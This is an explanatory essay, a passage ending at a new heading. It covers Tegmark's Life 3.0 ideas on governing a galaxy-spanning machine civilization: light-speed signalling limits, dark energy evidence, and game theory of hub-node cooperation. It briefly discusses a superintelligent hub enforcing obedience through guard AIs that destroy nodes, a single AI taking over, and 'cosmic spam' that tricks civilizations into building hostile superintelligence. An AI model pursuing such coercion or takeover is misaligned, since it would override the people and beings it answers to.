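# Governing a civilization limited by the speed of light: the cosmic hierarchies of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

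## What Life 3.0 says about a civilization spread across galaxies

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2017 book by Max Tegmark, a physicist and cosmologist at MIT. The title refers to life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software. Most of the book deals with the coming decades and centuries, but Chapter 6, "Our Cosmic Endowment: The Next Billion Years and Beyond", is about a time when the descendants of Earth's life, probably machines, have settled many galaxies. In the section "Cosmic Hierarchies", Tegmark asks how such a civilization could hold together. No message travels faster than light, and light takes about 100,000 years to cross our Galaxy, so a ruler at the center would learn of a rebellion at the edge some 50,000 years after it happened.

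Tegmark's answer is a hierarchy. At the top is a hub, a central superintelligence (a general intelligence far beyond the human level) that tries to coordinate a region. Below it are nodes, subordinate civilizations or computers. In one version, each node is the size of a solar system and the hub runs a galaxy. In a larger version, the nodes are whole galaxies. The hub can reward its nodes, mostly with information, such as answers to hard scientific questions or a backup copy of a node's mind that will outlast the node's hardware. In return, the nodes run very long computations or help move matter on a cosmic scale.

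The hub can also threaten nodes, but it is too far away to punish them promptly, so it would station a guard AI near each one. Tegmark imagines the guard as rather dumb, because a dumb machine is easier to keep loyal. It would check whether the node obeys the rules and, if not, destroy it with an exploding star or, for a node the size of a galaxy, by turning the central black hole into a quasar. The model is Rome, which could not march an army to a distant province quickly and relied partly on local troops to intimidate people there.

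### From one planet to many galaxies

Tegmark starts from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough to design better AI systems, and the process repeats until they far exceed human ability. He thinks the details don't matter for this chapter because its timescale is so much longer. If the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang were compressed into a week, the ten thousand years that his previous two chapters cover would pass in under half a second.

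The explosion leads to a technological plateau, where only the laws of physics limit technology. Tegmark cites a result by his MIT colleague Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, 36 orders of magnitude more than the computer Tegmark was typing on. In *Our Next Billion Years*, a magazine excerpt from the book, Tegmark reasons that two superintelligent civilizations will probably have reached the same technological level long before they meet, so neither could easily conquer the other. By the same reasoning, neither a hub nor a mature node can out-invent the other. The node doesn't need engineering knowledge from the hub, only results that take enormous computation to find.

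At the plateau, the only basic resource left is ordinary matter, meaning anything made of atoms or their parts. Advanced technology can rearrange it into whatever its owner wants, or turn some of it into energy. A civilization that already does all it can with its matter can therefore do more only by expanding to get more. Tegmark argues that almost any goal takes resources. He grants that future life might be too complacent to expand, but says that if life arises in many places, the ambitious kinds will end up with nearly all of the cosmos.

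The civilization expands by sending out seed probes, small robots that a giant laser pushes toward other stars. On arrival, a probe lands on an asteroid or planet and builds an antenna big enough to receive instructions that its home civilization transmits at the speed of light, so it need not carry the plans for a civilization. It then builds lasers and launches new probes. This detail deserves more attention than Tegmark gives it, because the sender can decide what kind of civilization the probe will build, which gives a hub some control over a node before the node exists.

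In Tegmark's example, a probe takes 20 years to travel 10 light-years to the next star, then spends 10 years settling there and building the next lasers and probes. The frontier therefore moves 10 light-years every 30 years, an average of a third of the speed of light, although the probes themselves travel at half. At that pace settlers would cross the Galaxy in about 300,000 years. Slow expansion is a greater disadvantage between galaxies, because the number of galaxies a civilization can ever settle is proportional to the cube of its speed. By Tegmark's formula, (v/c)³, a frontier moving at a third of light speed would reach only 1/27 as many galaxies as one moving at light speed.

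Others besides Tegmark have explored this idea. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an earlier model by the same researchers in which a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. They meant the model to show that such expansion was possible and had not tuned it for speed.

### The cosmic endowment

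The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite even if space is infinite. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe, carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them, and Tegmark puts the number within reach at about ten billion. He measures the stock in protons and neutrons:

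| Region | Particles |
|---|---|
| Earth's biosphere | 10⁴³ |
| Earth | 10⁵¹ |
| The Solar System | 10⁵⁷ |
| Our Galaxy | 10⁶⁹ |
| Everything reachable at half the speed of light | 10⁷⁵ |
| Everything reachable at the speed of light | 10⁷⁶ |
| The observable universe | 10⁷⁸ |

These figures are rough and not quite consistent with the surrounding text. Ten billion galaxies like ours, at 10⁶⁹ particles each, would hold 10⁷⁹ particles, a thousand times the figure for everything reachable. (This calculation is not Tegmark's.) Many galaxies are smaller than ours, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. The argument about hubs and nodes holds despite the discrepancy.

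The idea behind the term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) wrote of "our great common endowment of negentropy", meaning roughly the universe's store of usable energy, which runs down even when nobody uses it. To estimate the loss, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once, so each century of delay in settling it loses about 10³⁸ possible lives. If only biological humans are counted, with ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives per second of delay.

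Bostrom took this as a reason for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving late loses little compared with never arriving. For a standard utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers mostly followed that emphasis. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, authors now tend to use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay. Tegmark is also concerned with failure.

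Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changes the phrase to "our cosmic endowment" and expands the region to everything that probes from Earth could reach. Pablo (2022), in another entry of the same encyclopedia, gives Bostrom's range as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the total computation as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives.

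Tegmark quotes that number alongside a far larger one, over 10⁶⁹ lives. Bostrom counts only starlight captured by Dyson spheres (shells of collectors around stars), and he assumes conventional computers running close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must give up as heat to erase one bit. Tegmark supposes that future life could use all the reachable matter and compute near Lloyd's limits. At those limits, a step that lasts a time τ needs an energy of at least h/4τ, where h is Planck's constant, so slow steps run in parallel each need very little energy.

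A rough calculation, which is neither Bostrom's nor Tegmark's, shows that the gap between their estimates comes from the energy each assigns to a simulated life. Bostrom puts a simulated life of a hundred years at about 10²⁷ operations. At the room-temperature Landauer limit of some 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, that life would take 3 million joules. Tegmark begins with a 13-watt brain, which uses 4 × 10¹⁰ joules in a century, and draws on Lloyd's work for the possibility of making it a quadrillion times more efficient. That would reduce the energy to 4 × 10⁻⁵ joules per life, lower than Bostrom's figure by a factor close to 10¹¹, which accounts for the entire gap. Using all the matter instead of starlight should add another factor of about a thousand, but Bostrom's higher star counts imply more matter than Tegmark's table allows, which offsets most of that increase.

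Bostrom's figure is a deliberately cautious lower bound, while Tegmark's is close to the maximum that known physics allows. Neither figure is a forecast. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that Bostrom estimates how many people could exist, not how many to expect. Newberry puts the expected number on the order of 10³⁰, after weighing futures that range from humanity never leaving Earth to humanity settling everything within reach.

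### Why Tegmark thinks the loss would be total

Tegmark thinks that we are probably alone in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, and that nobody else will settle these galaxies. Human extinction would therefore matter more on the cosmic scale than if someone else were going to settle them anyway.

Tegmark's argument concerns the distance to our nearest neighbors, written in meters as a one followed by some number of zeros. Nobody knows how often life begins or becomes intelligent, so the number of zeros could reasonably be 21, or 40, or more than 100. With fewer than about 22, the neighbors would be inside our Galaxy, and there should be so many civilizations that we would probably have noticed one. With more than 26, they would be outside the observable universe. Only a number from about 22 to 26 would put neighbors inside the observable universe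 but leave them unnoticed so far. Tegmark calls the chance of this "rather small" and gives no figure. If every whole number of zeros from 22 to 102 were equally likely, the chance would be 5 in 81, or about 6 percent.

This argument depends on that even spread. Some experts think life or intelligence is almost inevitable on a habitable planet, and they have no reason to consider a hundred zeros as likely as 23. Tegmark says that his is a minority view and that he may well be wrong. But his moral conclusion requires only that we may be alone. In that case, by destroying ourselves we may empty the universe for good, and the stars would burn out as what he calls a "meaningless waste". Bostrom was more careful and limited his 2003 estimate to one supercluster, partly because the larger the region, the less sure we can be that others will not get there first. He also stated the ethical premises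 that Tegmark leaves mostly unspoken: that the value of good lives adds up, and that a life matters just as much if it comes later.

If the civilization is alone in the universe, the hub has less to offer its nodes. Tegmark thinks nodes might value defense against outside threats, among other benefits, but that defense is worth little in an empty universe unless the threat comes from other nodes.

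### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson's review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, disputes the book's starting point. "Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement. Hanson reads Tegmark as believing that some simple, undiscovered design would let a machine become vastly better at thinking in general, and then pick up any particular skill with little data or hardware. He sees no good reason to expect this, because people mostly learn specific skills and transfer them badly, and technology has mostly advanced gradually, with one team seldom far ahead of the others. Even the human capacity for language and culture, the nearest precedent he can find, took roughly a million years to make humans dominant on Earth. Hanson is equally unpersuaded that a world of many AIs would naturally become a world with one. A slow historical trend toward wider coordination, he writes, hardly implies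 that a single AI will quickly take over.

The review does not discuss the cosmic chapter, and its criticisms leave much of that chapter unaffected. The speed of light would make distant rule difficult for any civilization that spread far enough, whether its technology took three days or three thousand years to mature. Tegmark's account does require technology to reach a plateau, but it could get there slowly.

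Hanson's second doubt is more serious. A hub that grew out of a single dominant AI could write the instructions for every probe and place a guard beside every node from the start. If many rival powers left Earth together, none could do this. Each might become the hub of its own territory and face the same delays within it, but a hub for the whole civilization would have to win over nodes that were already independent and just as advanced as itself. Tegmark has another argument for large hierarchies that does not depend on a sudden takeover. In chapter 4 he describes power hierarchies as Nash equilibria, arrangements in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, and he expects them to grow as communication and transport improve. Both have kept improving on Earth, but the speed of light limits how far they can improve across a galaxy.

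### Physics and guesswork in the chapter

The limit on how far a civilization can spread, the energy in a kilogram of matter and Lloyd's bounds on computing all follow from established theory, provided that dark energy stays constant. Some of the engineering is less certain, and Tegmark is fairly open about this. He lists the efficiency of the "sphalerizer", a hypothetical power plant that would heat matter to quadrillions of degrees and convert much of it into energy, as "50%?", with his own question mark.

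The political claims are even more tentative. Tegmark writes "My guess is" when he introduces the idea that distant regions would exchange almost nothing but information, but he calls it "likely" in the chapter's closing summary. He says a hub could use a guard AI, but does not assess whether the explosion would reliably kill the node or whether a superintelligent node could disarm a stupid guard. He makes no prediction on the largest question, whether mutual benefit or brutal threats would hold a cosmic civilization together. He writes that physics appears to allow both, so the outcome will depend on the goals and values that prevail.

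## Calculations from physics: how delay and cosmic expansion limit communication

A cosmic civilization's values may determine whether rewards or threats hold it together, but physics limits how often its hub and nodes can exchange messages. The travel time of light slows every exchange, and over the longest distances the accelerating expansion of the universe ends contact.

### Why large minds think slowly

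In "Thought Hierarchies", part of chapter 6, Tegmark first applies the speed limit to a single mind. A fly can dodge a person's hand because signals travel a shorter distance between its eyes, brain and muscles than they do in a person. A computer can't finish a thought that involves all its parts until information has crossed it, which takes at least the computer's width divided by the speed of light. A mind as wide as our Galaxy could have only one global thought every 100,000 years. An Earth-sized computer, which light crosses in about 0.04 seconds, could have many per second. A mind a billion light-years wide would need a billion years per thought, and Tegmark estimates that it would have time for about ten before dark energy broke it into pieces that could no longer communicate.

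Large animals cope with this problem by leaving urgent jobs to small, fast parts. A simple circuit handles the blink reflex, so the eye closes before information about the fly reaches most of the brain. Tegmark expects cosmic life to do the same and keep each computation as local as possible. A task that fits on a one-kilogram computer would gain nothing from a galaxy-sized one that had to wait 100,000 years after every step.

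By the same division, a node as wide as Earth's orbit, about 17 light-minutes, could have three billion thoughts in the time a galaxy-wide mind has one. A hub could keep its own thinking fast by staying compact, but its messages would still be slow. A report from the edge of the Galaxy and the center's reply would together take 100,000 years, so nodes at the edge would have to make more urgent decisions themselves.

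### How dark energy limits reach

Between galaxies, cosmic expansion adds a second problem. Tegmark compares it to chasing a train that is accelerating away from the platform. A runner who starts close enough can catch it, but nobody who starts beyond a critical distance ever will. At the speed of light, that distance is about 17 billion light-years. Tegmark says that more than 98 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe lie beyond it, although his own counts of 10 billion reachable galaxies out of 200 billion visible ones give 95 percent.

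To calculate this distance, cosmologists use a map that expands with the universe, so that galaxies keep nearly fixed positions on it. Let a(t) be the size of the universe at time t relative to today, so that a = 1 now and a = 2 when distances have doubled. In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, but on the map this counts as only c dt/a. The farthest that light leaving today can ever get is the sum of all these steps:

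Rmax = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

With constant dark energy, expansion keeps accelerating, so each billion years adds less to the sum than the one before, and the sum approaches a finite value. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts this value at 16.6 billion light-years, which agrees with Tegmark's rounder figure. In a universe with only matter, expansion would slow down, the sum would grow without limit, and light would eventually reach everything.

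We can also use this number to check Tegmark's estimate that a cosmic mind could have ten thoughts. Light can still cross a region that is now a billion light-years wide 16 times, or make eight round trips, so his estimate is about right. Each crossing would take longer than the last because the region expands with the universe, and all 16 would take more than 50 billion years.

Settlers moving at speed v travel only v/c times as far as light, and the number of galaxies in a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The number of galaxies they can reach is therefore proportional to Tegmark's (v/c)³, so every 1 percent of extra speed gives 3 percent more galaxies. This rule assumes that the frontier keeps its speed relative to the galaxies it passes, but cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to its surroundings. To maintain their speed, settlers could relaunch from each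 new galaxy or use a design from an earlier paper by Olson that Tegmark describes, in which "expanders" scoop up matter in flight and turn it into fuel and copies of themselves.

### Olson's limit on conversation

Reaching a galaxy doesn't guarantee that anyone there can ever report back. Olson, a physicist, worked out how much contact remains by treating Rmax as a budget. Anything that takes time uses up as much of the budget as light could have traveled meanwhile. With v as a fraction of the speed of light, settling a galaxy at map distance R uses R/v, and each signal between that galaxy and home uses another R. If exactly n signals can pass, one after another, before the budget runs out, then

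R/v + nR = Rmax, so R = v Rmax / (1 + vn).

Setting n = 0 gives v Rmax, the edge of the settled region. Dividing the two distances and cubing the result gives the share of the settled volume that can exchange at least n signals with home:

1/(1 + vn)³.

A hub that wants to answer a colony's report with an order, and then learn whether the colony obeyed, needs three signals in sequence: the colony's report, the hub's order, and the colony's reply.

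| Speed of the frontier | Can signal home | Can also get a reply | Can also answer the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to light speed | 12.5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 1/2 of light speed | 29.6% | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| 1/3 of light speed | 42.2% | 21.6% | 12.5% |
| 0.26 of light speed | 50% | 28.5% | 17.7% |

Olson notes that seven eighths of the settled volume stays permanently silent at near light speed, and half does at 0.26 of light speed. The other percentages come from putting numbers into the formula.

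In Tegmark's example, the frontier moves at a third of the speed of light. Light travels 3R in the time the frontier takes to reach a galaxy at distance R, so the settled region ends at 16.6/3, or about 5.5 billion light-years. Including a signal home raises the total to 4R and reduces the radius to about 4.2 billion light-years. Including a reply raises it to 5R and reduces the radius to 3.3 billion. About 42 percent of the settled galaxies, or (3/4)³, could therefore get a signal home, and about 22 percent, or (3/5)³, could also receive a reply. If light could reach ten billion galaxies, this civilization would settle some 370 million. Signals from about 210 million of them would never reach home, and only 80 million could report and receive a reply.

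Even these shares overstate how much communication is practical, because for a colony right at a boundary, the last signal arrives only in the infinite future, when expansion has stretched its waves until they carry almost no energy.

Slower expansion lets a larger share of settled galaxies report to the hub, but it reduces the number that can. A frontier moving near light speed settles so many more galaxies that a larger share cannot report back, but eight times as many can as when the frontier moves at a third of light speed.

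Although no message from the silent galaxies can reach home, the same budget shows that every colony, even at the very edge, can receive some messages from home after its founding if home sent them early enough. A hub could therefore make laws for the silent galaxies but would never find out whether the colonies there obeyed them or even existed.

Galaxies closer to us could exchange far more signals with the Milky Way. Olson calculates about 2,770 successive signals for NGC 300, which is about 6 million light-years away and is the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbors). The number is about 1,510 for the nearest separate group of galaxies and around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, which is 230 million light-years away.

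No such limit applies within a gravitationally bound group or cluster of galaxies, because expansion never separates its members. Andromeda will stay within range of the Milky Way, so expansion does not limit the number of signals the two galaxies can exchange. Each signal still takes millions of years at today's distance.

These limits make Tegmark's larger hierarchy, a cosmic hub with whole galaxies as nodes, much harder to sustain than the smaller one. The hub could hold long conversations with neighboring groups and short ones with nearby superclusters, but none with most of its galaxies. Tegmark likewise expects dark energy to break a civilization of a million galaxies into thousands of disconnected regions over tens of billions of years, the largest being clusters of about a thousand galaxies. In his timetable, most galaxies are out of reach after 10¹¹ years and the last stars burn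 out after 10¹⁴, so each cluster would be isolated for nearly all of the remaining age of stars.

Olson asks why anyone would settle galaxies too distant to send a signal home. Bostrom had argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would want distant resources, to run calculations for it and build up its defenses. Olson replies that such a superintelligence would gain nothing from galaxies that far away and would presumably stop short of them. Expansion would continue only if the settlers of each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next. The outermost regions would then belong to colonies that never needed a hub's approval to expand.

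Olson's model leaves out other civilizations. If there were any, they would probably claim the outer regions first. The expanding civilization would then be smaller, but a larger share of it could communicate with home.

### Tegmark's remedies

In "Staying Connected via Cosmic Engineering", Tegmark considers how a civilization could gather matter into its home cluster before dark energy carries it away. One method is to nudge a third star into an orbiting pair, which can fling one of the three out at great speed, especially if some of them are black holes. Tegmark doubts this could move more than a tiny fraction of the matter far enough. A superintelligence might do better by turning outlying galaxies into spacecraft, or by converting their matter into light and beaming it home.

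Olson's budget can be used to calculate the distances over which these methods could work, although neither author does so. If matter returns at the speed the settlers went out, the journey home uses as much of the budget as the journey out, so only galaxies within half the settled radius, an eighth of the total, could send any. Beams of light could come from as far away as reports could, but expansion would drain most of the energy from the most distant beams.

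A stable wormhole, a shortcut through spacetime, would keep two galaxies in near-instant contact however far apart they drifted. Einstein's theory permits wormholes, but they require a strange form of matter with negative density, which may not exist. Tegmark concedes that useful wormholes may be impossible.

In Tegmark's last option, the civilization gives up on keeping the outlying galaxies. It would turn them into computers that use up their matter as fast as possible and send home the answers to hard questions before contact ends. Tegmark calls this "slash-and-burn" and thinks it especially suitable for regions that can be reached only by "cosmic spam", broadcasts that trick young civilizations into building a hostile superintelligence. But the broadcast and the answer must both arrive before contact ends, so nothing beyond 8.3 billion light-years could reply in time. If probes travel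 at a third of light speed, their colonies can report home only from within about 4.2 billion light-years. Spam could therefore bring in extra answers from a shell between 4.2 and 8.3 billion light-years away, but only if that shell already had inhabitants, and Tegmark thinks it probably has none.

### Slowing the clocks

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, suggest that a civilization could shorten the delays its members experience by moving everyone at close to the speed of light. In relativity, a moving clock runs slow compared with clocks at rest, by the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A lone traveler could cross the Galaxy in a few decades of personal time, but tens of thousands of years would pass at home. If everyone moved, nobody would stay behind to age. With a slowdown factor of 10,000, which requires a speed within one part in 200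 million of light's, crossing the 87,400 light-years of the Milky Way would take under nine years by the ships' clocks, plus time to speed up and slow down. Reiss and Feng calculate that a civilization using the whole energy output of one star could power this.

They also consider settling close to the black hole at the center of our Galaxy, in orbits that would need constant correction. Tidal forces, which pull harder on one side of a body than on the other, would limit the slowdown for humans there to a factor of about 100.

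Slowing clocks by a factor of 10,000 would make the 100,000-year exchange between a hub and nodes at the edge of the Galaxy feel like ten years. But Olson's limit is on the number of signals, so slow clocks would not allow any more messages between distant galaxies. Machine minds could get the same effect more easily by running their processors slowly. Either way, every node would have to take part, because one that kept its clocks at normal speed would have 10,000 times as long to think and build between messages. Reiss and Feng see a related danger from outsiders, because ships at such speeds are easy to destroy and hostile civilizations can arise relatively quickly. They take this as support for the "dark forest" hypothesis, in which civilizations hide because any other might attack.

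### Is dark energy constant?

Tegmark's and Olson's figures assume that dark energy stays constant, as measurements suggested in 2017. Tegmark called the possibility that it might decay "a glimmer of hope" for cosmic settlers. The evidence has since shifted somewhat toward decay.

Most of the evidence that dark energy may be changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps tens of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler to measure how fast the universe has expanded at different times. In March 2025 the DESI team released results from three years of data, which Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) presented as hints of such a change.

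Researchers describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The density stays constant if w is exactly −1 and falls as space expands if w is higher. Researchers express the strength of the evidence that dark energy changes in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant, a 3σ result would arise by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery.

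According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), the DESI team found a 3.1σ preference for changing dark energy when it combined its map with the afterglow of the Big Bang. Adding supernovae, exploding stars whose known brightness reveals their distance, gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalog. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the 4.2σ result, which relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, fell to 3.2σ after that survey's team recalibrated them. The paper's own analysis, using five formulas for how w might change, gave 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

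In the broadest test so far, the Dark Energy Survey's *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combined the survey's supernovae, galaxy positions and measurements of how gravity bends light with the DESI data and the Big Bang's afterglow. It found a 3.0σ departure from constant dark energy, with w around −0.82 today. Leaving out any one kind of data gave 2.3σ to 3.2σ, so no single method produces the whole signal, but the paper still calls it a "weak preference". Misjudged error bars don't seem to explain it either. When *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) allowed the published errors to vary, the preference fell only from 3.15σ to 3.07σ.

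Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh as "very convinced" that expansion differs from what the standard theory predicts, and reports that George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University made the more radical claim that expansion is no longer accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects this claim.

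The effect on a hub depends on how much dark energy weakens, if at all. If it weakens but expansion keeps accelerating strongly enough, Rmax grows but remains finite. More galaxies come within reach, and NGC 300 receives more than 2,770 signals. Olson's percentages stay the same because Rmax cancels out of the formula, so at a third of light speed, 58 percent of the settled volume would still be silent.

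If cosmic expansion stops accelerating for good, the limit disappears. Every colony could eventually report home, slow settlers would reach the same galaxies as fast ones, only later, and a civilization would not need to burn outlying galaxies for quick answers. A rough extrapolation of the best fit by Abbott and colleagues, which they did not make themselves, puts the end of the acceleration about nine billion years from now. This estimate is not very reliable, because their formula describes past expansion and is not based on a theory that predicts the future.

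Dark energy could also turn negative and make the universe collapse in a Big Crunch, which Schilling calls a remote possibility. Time would then end, so even a gravitationally bound group could exchange only a finite number of signals. In 2017 Tegmark gave this ending a 9 percent chance, endless expansion 40 percent, dark energy growing until it tears galaxies apart 1 percent, and none of these 50 percent.

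The 100,000-year exchange with the edge of the Galaxy doesn't depend on dark energy, so a galactic hub would face much the same delays unless the universe collapses or rips apart. Dark energy does affect the prospects of a hub for many galaxies, and our estimate of those prospects could change soon. DESI has finished its planned five-year map, and the first dark energy results from the full survey are expected in 2027, according to IFAE's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring* (2026).

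## Arguments from economics and politics: would distant regions cooperate?

A hub and its nodes within one galaxy can exchange messages indefinitely if they can wait for the replies. Whether the nodes would do what the hub asks depends on what they stand to gain or lose, and Tegmark uses game theory to analyze this.

### Why hierarchies form

In "Game Theory and Power Hierarchies", part of chapter 4, Tegmark explains power hierarchies as Nash equilibria, in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Cooperation in a large group tempts some members to cheat, so everyone may gain by giving up some power to a higher level that can punish cheaters. For example, people accept governments that enforce laws, and the cells of a body benefit from an immune system that kills cancerous cells. The equilibrium must also hold between levels. If citizens get too little in return for obeying a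 government, they may overthrow it.

Very different hierarchies can meet this condition, some relying mainly on benefits and others mainly on fear. Employees are free to leave most companies, for example, while citizens of North Korea can't leave their country. We therefore can't use the theory to predict which kind of hierarchy a cosmic civilization would have, or whether it would have one at all. Tegmark thinks that a single world government would probably be stable even with today's technology, but that people might be unable or unwilling to switch to it.

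In "How Technology Affects Hierarchies", Tegmark also points to a historical trend toward coordination on larger scales. Better communication makes coordination easier, and better transport makes it more valuable, because people gain more from moving themselves and goods over long distances. Language allowed humans to form villages, and later inventions made ancient empires possible. Tegmark expects superintelligence to extend the trend to galaxies, though with looser control from the top, because unnecessary coordination over long distances is wasteful.

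Chapter 6 weakens half of this argument. The argument says that better transport makes hierarchies grow by making trade more valuable, but Tegmark expects almost nobody to ship goods between stars, so trade would do little to support hierarchies that span them.

### What hubs and nodes could trade

Trade normally benefits both sides because the relative cost of making things varies from place to place. In "Controlling with the Carrot", Tegmark imagines one region where a kilogram of silver costs as much to mine as 300 kilograms of copper, and another where it costs only as much as 100 kilograms. If they swap 200 kilograms of copper for one of silver, each gains the equivalent of 100 kilograms of copper. But a superintelligence that can rearrange particles into any kind of matter could turn its own copper into silver instead of trading for it. It would not need to import machinery either,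 since it would have the know-how and the raw material to build its own.

Distance would prevent most of this trade even without such technology. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, worked out why in an article that he wrote in 1978, describing it as a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject. A merchant who sends out a cargo gives up the interest that the same money could have earned at home. If the trip takes N years each way and the interest rate is r, the voyage must multiply the merchant's money by at least (1 + r)²ᴺ. In Tegmark's example, relative prices differ by a factor of three. At 1 percent interest, the round trip could then take no more than 110 years, so ships at half the speed of light could trade only with planets within about 28 light-years. (This combined calculation is neither author's.)

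Information is much better suited to long distances. It travels at the speed of light, and the seller keeps a copy. Tegmark guesses that it will be almost the only thing sent between distant regions, except for bulk matter or energy for cosmic engineering. He suggests that they could trade scientific answers, digital entertainment, and some kind of cosmic cryptocurrency.

Tegmark thinks nodes might want answers, backups of their minds, technologies they could not develop alone, defense against outsiders, and the pleasure of belonging to something greater. The hub, in turn, might want help with cosmic engineering and with long computations whose results it doesn't need soon.

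Some of these rewards look weaker on closer inspection. New technologies would be worth little to a node already at the plateau. A node 26,000 light-years from the hub, about our distance from the center of the Galaxy, would wait 52,000 years for the answer to a question, so it would ask only if its own computers needed longer than that to work out the answer. The hub could broadcast answers before anyone asked, but it would struggle to charge for them, because the first buyer could pass copies to its neighbors. If the node were attacked, help would arrive at least 52,000 years after the node called for it.

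Proofs are well suited to trade because a buyer can usually check a proof far more easily than find one. A backup stored at the hub is harder to trust because the node needs it only after its own hardware has failed, when it can no longer complain if the hub has deleted the copy.

### Whether bargains survive delay

Tegmark does not calculate how long a delay can be before a bargain breaks down, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, allows a rough estimate. Suppose two partners continually choose whether to keep a bargain or cheat. For illustration, each gets 3 a year if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and one who cheats while the other cooperates gets 5. Each partner cooperates until it learns that the other has cheated, then cheats forever.

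Delay favors the cheat. News of the cheating takes time to reach the victim, and the victim's response takes just as long to come back. The cheat therefore collects 5 a year for the whole round-trip delay L, and 1 a year after that. Partners also care less about later rewards. If r is the yearly discount rate, a reward t years away is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same reward today. Over all future time, the two choices are worth

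Cooperating: 3/r

Cheating: [5(1 − e^(−rL)) + e^(−rL)]/r

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4e^(−rL), which simplifies to

e^(−rL) ≥ 1/2.

A partner will therefore keep the bargain only if it values a reward one round trip (time L) away at least half as much as the same reward today. The highest discount rate at which the bargain holds is ln 2/L, or about 0.69/L.

| Distance to partner | Round-trip delay | Highest workable discount rate per year |
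|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light-years (the nearest star system) | 8.8 years | 8% |
| 26,000 light-years (the center of the Galaxy) | 52,000 years | 0.0013% |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 0.000014% |

Someone who discounts the future at 3 percent a year could cooperate with partners up to about 12 light-years away. The payoffs matter much less than the distance. Raising the cheat's payoff from 5 to 9 would lower the highest discount rate that allows cooperation by a little more than half, but moving the partner from the nearest star to the center of the Galaxy would lower it by a factor of about 6,000. For galaxies that can never reply, L is infinite, and no discount rate above zero would allow cooperation.

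The discount rate includes risk as well as impatience. A perfectly patient node would still discount future rewards if the hub might collapse or abandon the bargain before delivering them. If the chance of that were one in 10,000 each year, the node could cooperate only with a hub within about 3,500 light-years. For it to cooperate with a hub at the center of the Galaxy, the annual chance would have to be below about one in 75,000.

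The model also assumes that partners notice cheating as soon as the evidence arrives. If the nearest partner took another century to notice, the highest workable rate would fall from 8 percent to about 0.6 percent. A node that could hide its cheating for good would have no reason to stop. A single lost signal that looked like cheating could also end cooperation forever. A more forgiving rule would avoid this but punish real cheats less. The model keeps the partners' goals and the stakes fixed, but during a 52,000-year exchange a node might change its goals or use its early gains to become too strong to punish. Even where cooperation can last, permanent mutual cheating is also a Nash equilibrium, so the partners might never start cooperating.

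The model is too pessimistic in one respect because it has only two players. A node that cheats a hub 26,000 light-years away may have neighbors five light-years away. If those neighbors also stopped cooperating with it, the punishment would arrive after about ten years, and the highest workable rate would rise to about 7 percent. The neighbors would need a reason to give up their own dealings with the cheat. Tegmark's guards would avoid that difficulty by using force.

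### When two civilizations meet

In "When Civilizations Clash", Tegmark considers two civilizations with no shared origin. He doubts that either could easily conquer the other, and thinks they may have little reason to try. If both wanted to prove beautiful theorems, for example, they could share their results and both be better off.

If two civilizations had different goals but were both open to argument, Tegmark expects they would compete by persuasion. The more persuasive side's goals would spread through the other's territory at the speed of light, faster than settlers could travel. He describes this as voluntary and says it would leave the converts better off. He allows that some civilizations, like a fundamentalist cult or a spreading virus, might have fixed goals and could not be persuaded.

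This is optimistic in two ways. First, civilizations can share theorems without loss, but not the matter they need to build computers, so two civilizations devoted to mathematics might trade proofs and still fight over a galaxy. Tegmark does note that fear of uncooperative rivals would encourage each side to grab empty regions first. Second, the most persuasive message is not always good for those who believe it. The "cosmic spam" he describes elsewhere in the chapter would spread in much the same way.

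### The dispute over government across light-years

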